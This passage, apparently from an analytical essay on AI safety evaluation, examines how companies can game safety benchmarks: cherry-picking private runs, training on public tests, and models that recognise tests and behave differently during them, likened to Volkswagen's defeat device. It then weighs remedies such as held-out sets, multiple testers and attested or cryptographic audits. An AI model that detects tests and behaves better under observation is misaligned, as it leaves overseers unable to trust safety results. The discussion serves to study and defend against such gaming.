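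*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found no explicit statement of the risk covered in 66 percent of them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that few agent benchmarks weight failures by severity. A company could therefore raise its score by fixing many trivial faults while leaving a catastrophic one unfixed.

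### Publishing the best of several tries

A company can also mislead people with accurate results by choosing which ones to publish. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also entered two slightly different versions of one model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but they disclosed this and described their experiment in detail.

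Chatbot Arena measures what people like, which is a poor guide to safety, but the same trick would work on a safety test. Suppose a company privately tests three versions of a system, all equally safe or unsafe, and releases one that passes. If the three results are independent, an unsafe system has a 22 percent chance of failing all three tests, compared with 60 percent for a single test. For a safe system, the chance falls from 20 percent to just under 1 percent. The test separation falls from 0.4 to 0.21 and the left side from $128 million to about $67 million, so cosmetic work becomes profitable again.

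Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions each developer can test. A safety evaluator could adopt the same rules. A company could still practise on its own copy of a public test without anyone outside seeing it do so.

### Training for the test

If a test is public, a company can train its model to pass it. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced 70 percent of a model's final training data with data from Chatbot Arena. The model's win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it gained little on other tasks. A company can also train on a test by accident, because test questions posted online may end up in its training data. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a finding that no major developer adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its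 tests.

If companies tune their models until the test catches only 30 percent of unsafe systems, the left side becomes

**0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 × $1,000 million = $32 million**

That is less than the $40 million in the base case, where results became public far less often. The outcome would be worse if only companies doing cosmetic work tuned to the test. The test would then flag 27 percent of them and 32 percent of the companies doing real work, so those doing real work would expect to lose $40 million more.

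Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars. American regulators tested emissions in a laboratory by running a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Any laboratory with the equipment could repeat the test. Volkswagen's software detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while it lasted, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by California's air regulator, CARB.

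Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California. Two of the cars broke the limit for nitrogen oxides. One emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount, and the other 5 to 20 times. Both passed every time in the laboratory, so more laboratory tests would not have exposed the excess emissions. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) identifies these two cars as Volkswagens. The third car mostly stayed within the limit on the road, except on hills, so ordinary driving conditions could not easily explain the Volkswagens' results.

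The regulators investigated and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the US regulator then added screening for such software to its routine checks. New tests soon found evidence of another such device in cars with larger engines, as CARB (2015) told Volkswagen that November. About 590,000 cars had the software, some from as early as the 2009 model year. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, on top of the cost of dealing with the cars.

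An AI model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if nobody at the company intended this. Testers could copy the road test by using ordinary customer accounts and realistic tasks, so that neither the model nor the company can detect the test. But a few days of driving were enough to expose the Volkswagens because they polluted on nearly every trip, whereas a model might do something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, which is more than any outside tester could afford to run.

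### Keeping part of the test secret

A private test is harder to train for, but outsiders can't check whether it is any good. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for planning and reasoning. Some questions still have to stay private because they would help an attacker.

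As a compromise, an evaluator could write 1,000 requests, publish 200 chosen at random and keep the other 800 secret. Before testing any model, the evaluator would also publish a hash of the secret requests, a short digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to them. A model that has seen none of the requests should do about equally well on both sets. If it refuses 98 percent of the published requests but only 80 percent of the secret ones, the company has probably trained it on the published set.

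The secret requests may not stay secret for long. To test a closed model, the evaluator has to send them to the company's servers, where the company can record them. Singh and colleagues note that developers who run their own models for Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt that visitors send to those models.

Evaluators can rotate the test by using new requests in each round and publishing the old ones, except the dangerous ones, so that others can check the requests and the scoring. But if a model refuses fewer requests than last year's model did, the new requests may be harder. To find out, the evaluator has to run last year's model on this year's test, which is impossible if the company has withdrawn that model.

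Using several independent testers also makes a company's task harder, because the company doesn't know what each tester will ask. Suppose three testers write their own tests, each as accurate as the base-case check, and the public believes a warning only if at least two agree. Together they would flag 65 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. With v at 0.8, the left side would rise from $128 million to $174 million. If all three used the same public test, they would mostly make the same mistakes, so the extra testers would add very little. A model that could recognise tests in general might also fool all three.

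For the most sensitive tests, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a confidential panel review the evidence withheld from the public. A company that could not show its evidence even to the panel could still describe the test, but could not use the result to argue that a model is safe enough to release. McCaslin and colleagues similarly suggest that an independent body, such as a government AI institute, read the withheld details and sign a statement for the published report. Either arrangement would be better than the company's word alone, but the public would again have to trust a small group of people.

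### Proving which test a company ran

Special hardware could reduce the need for that trust. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot look into. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how to run a safety test in this area. The company loads its model and the evaluator loads the test. The hardware computes hashes of both, runs the test, and signs a statement that ties those hashes to the score. The evaluator never sees the model's weights, and the company never sees the questions, so the evaluator can reuse them.

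The audit procedure in *Attestable Audits* could run only on smaller, compressed models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that such a statement is only as reliable as the hardware and the manufacturer's system for vouching for it. The public would therefore have to trust a chip maker, though it has less to gain from a good score than the AI company does.

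Cryptography can remove the need for trusted hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for proving mathematically that a model with fixed, secret weights achieved a stated score on public questions. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. Producing the proof takes extra computing power, which could make the method impractical for the largest models.

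A company could still obtain a proof for a carefully trained model and sell customers a different one. *Attestable Audits* therefore describes a further statement linking an individual reply to the audited model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) similarly uses a hash of the model's weights so customers can confirm which model produced each result.

A company could also run the test 50 times and publish only the best proof, unless the hardware recorded every attempt in a public log. Proofs can't fix a bad test either. For example, a model that labeled every R-Judge record unsafe could receive a valid certificate for its score of 0.69.

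### What outside tests cannot reach

A test of the finished system can't show whether the company followed its own safety process, so the inequality still includes the quality gain. Even when v is 0.8, real work is profitable only if it raises the probability that a system is safe by at least 25 percentage points.

Outsiders also can't test a model that a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

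Sealed hardware might let a company prove that an internal model had passed an agreed test without letting outsiders use the model. But outsiders would not know how many other internal models the company had, which systems its agents could enter, or whether anyone was monitoring the agents. To find out, an auditor would have to compare the company's list of tested models with its records of what was running on its computers.
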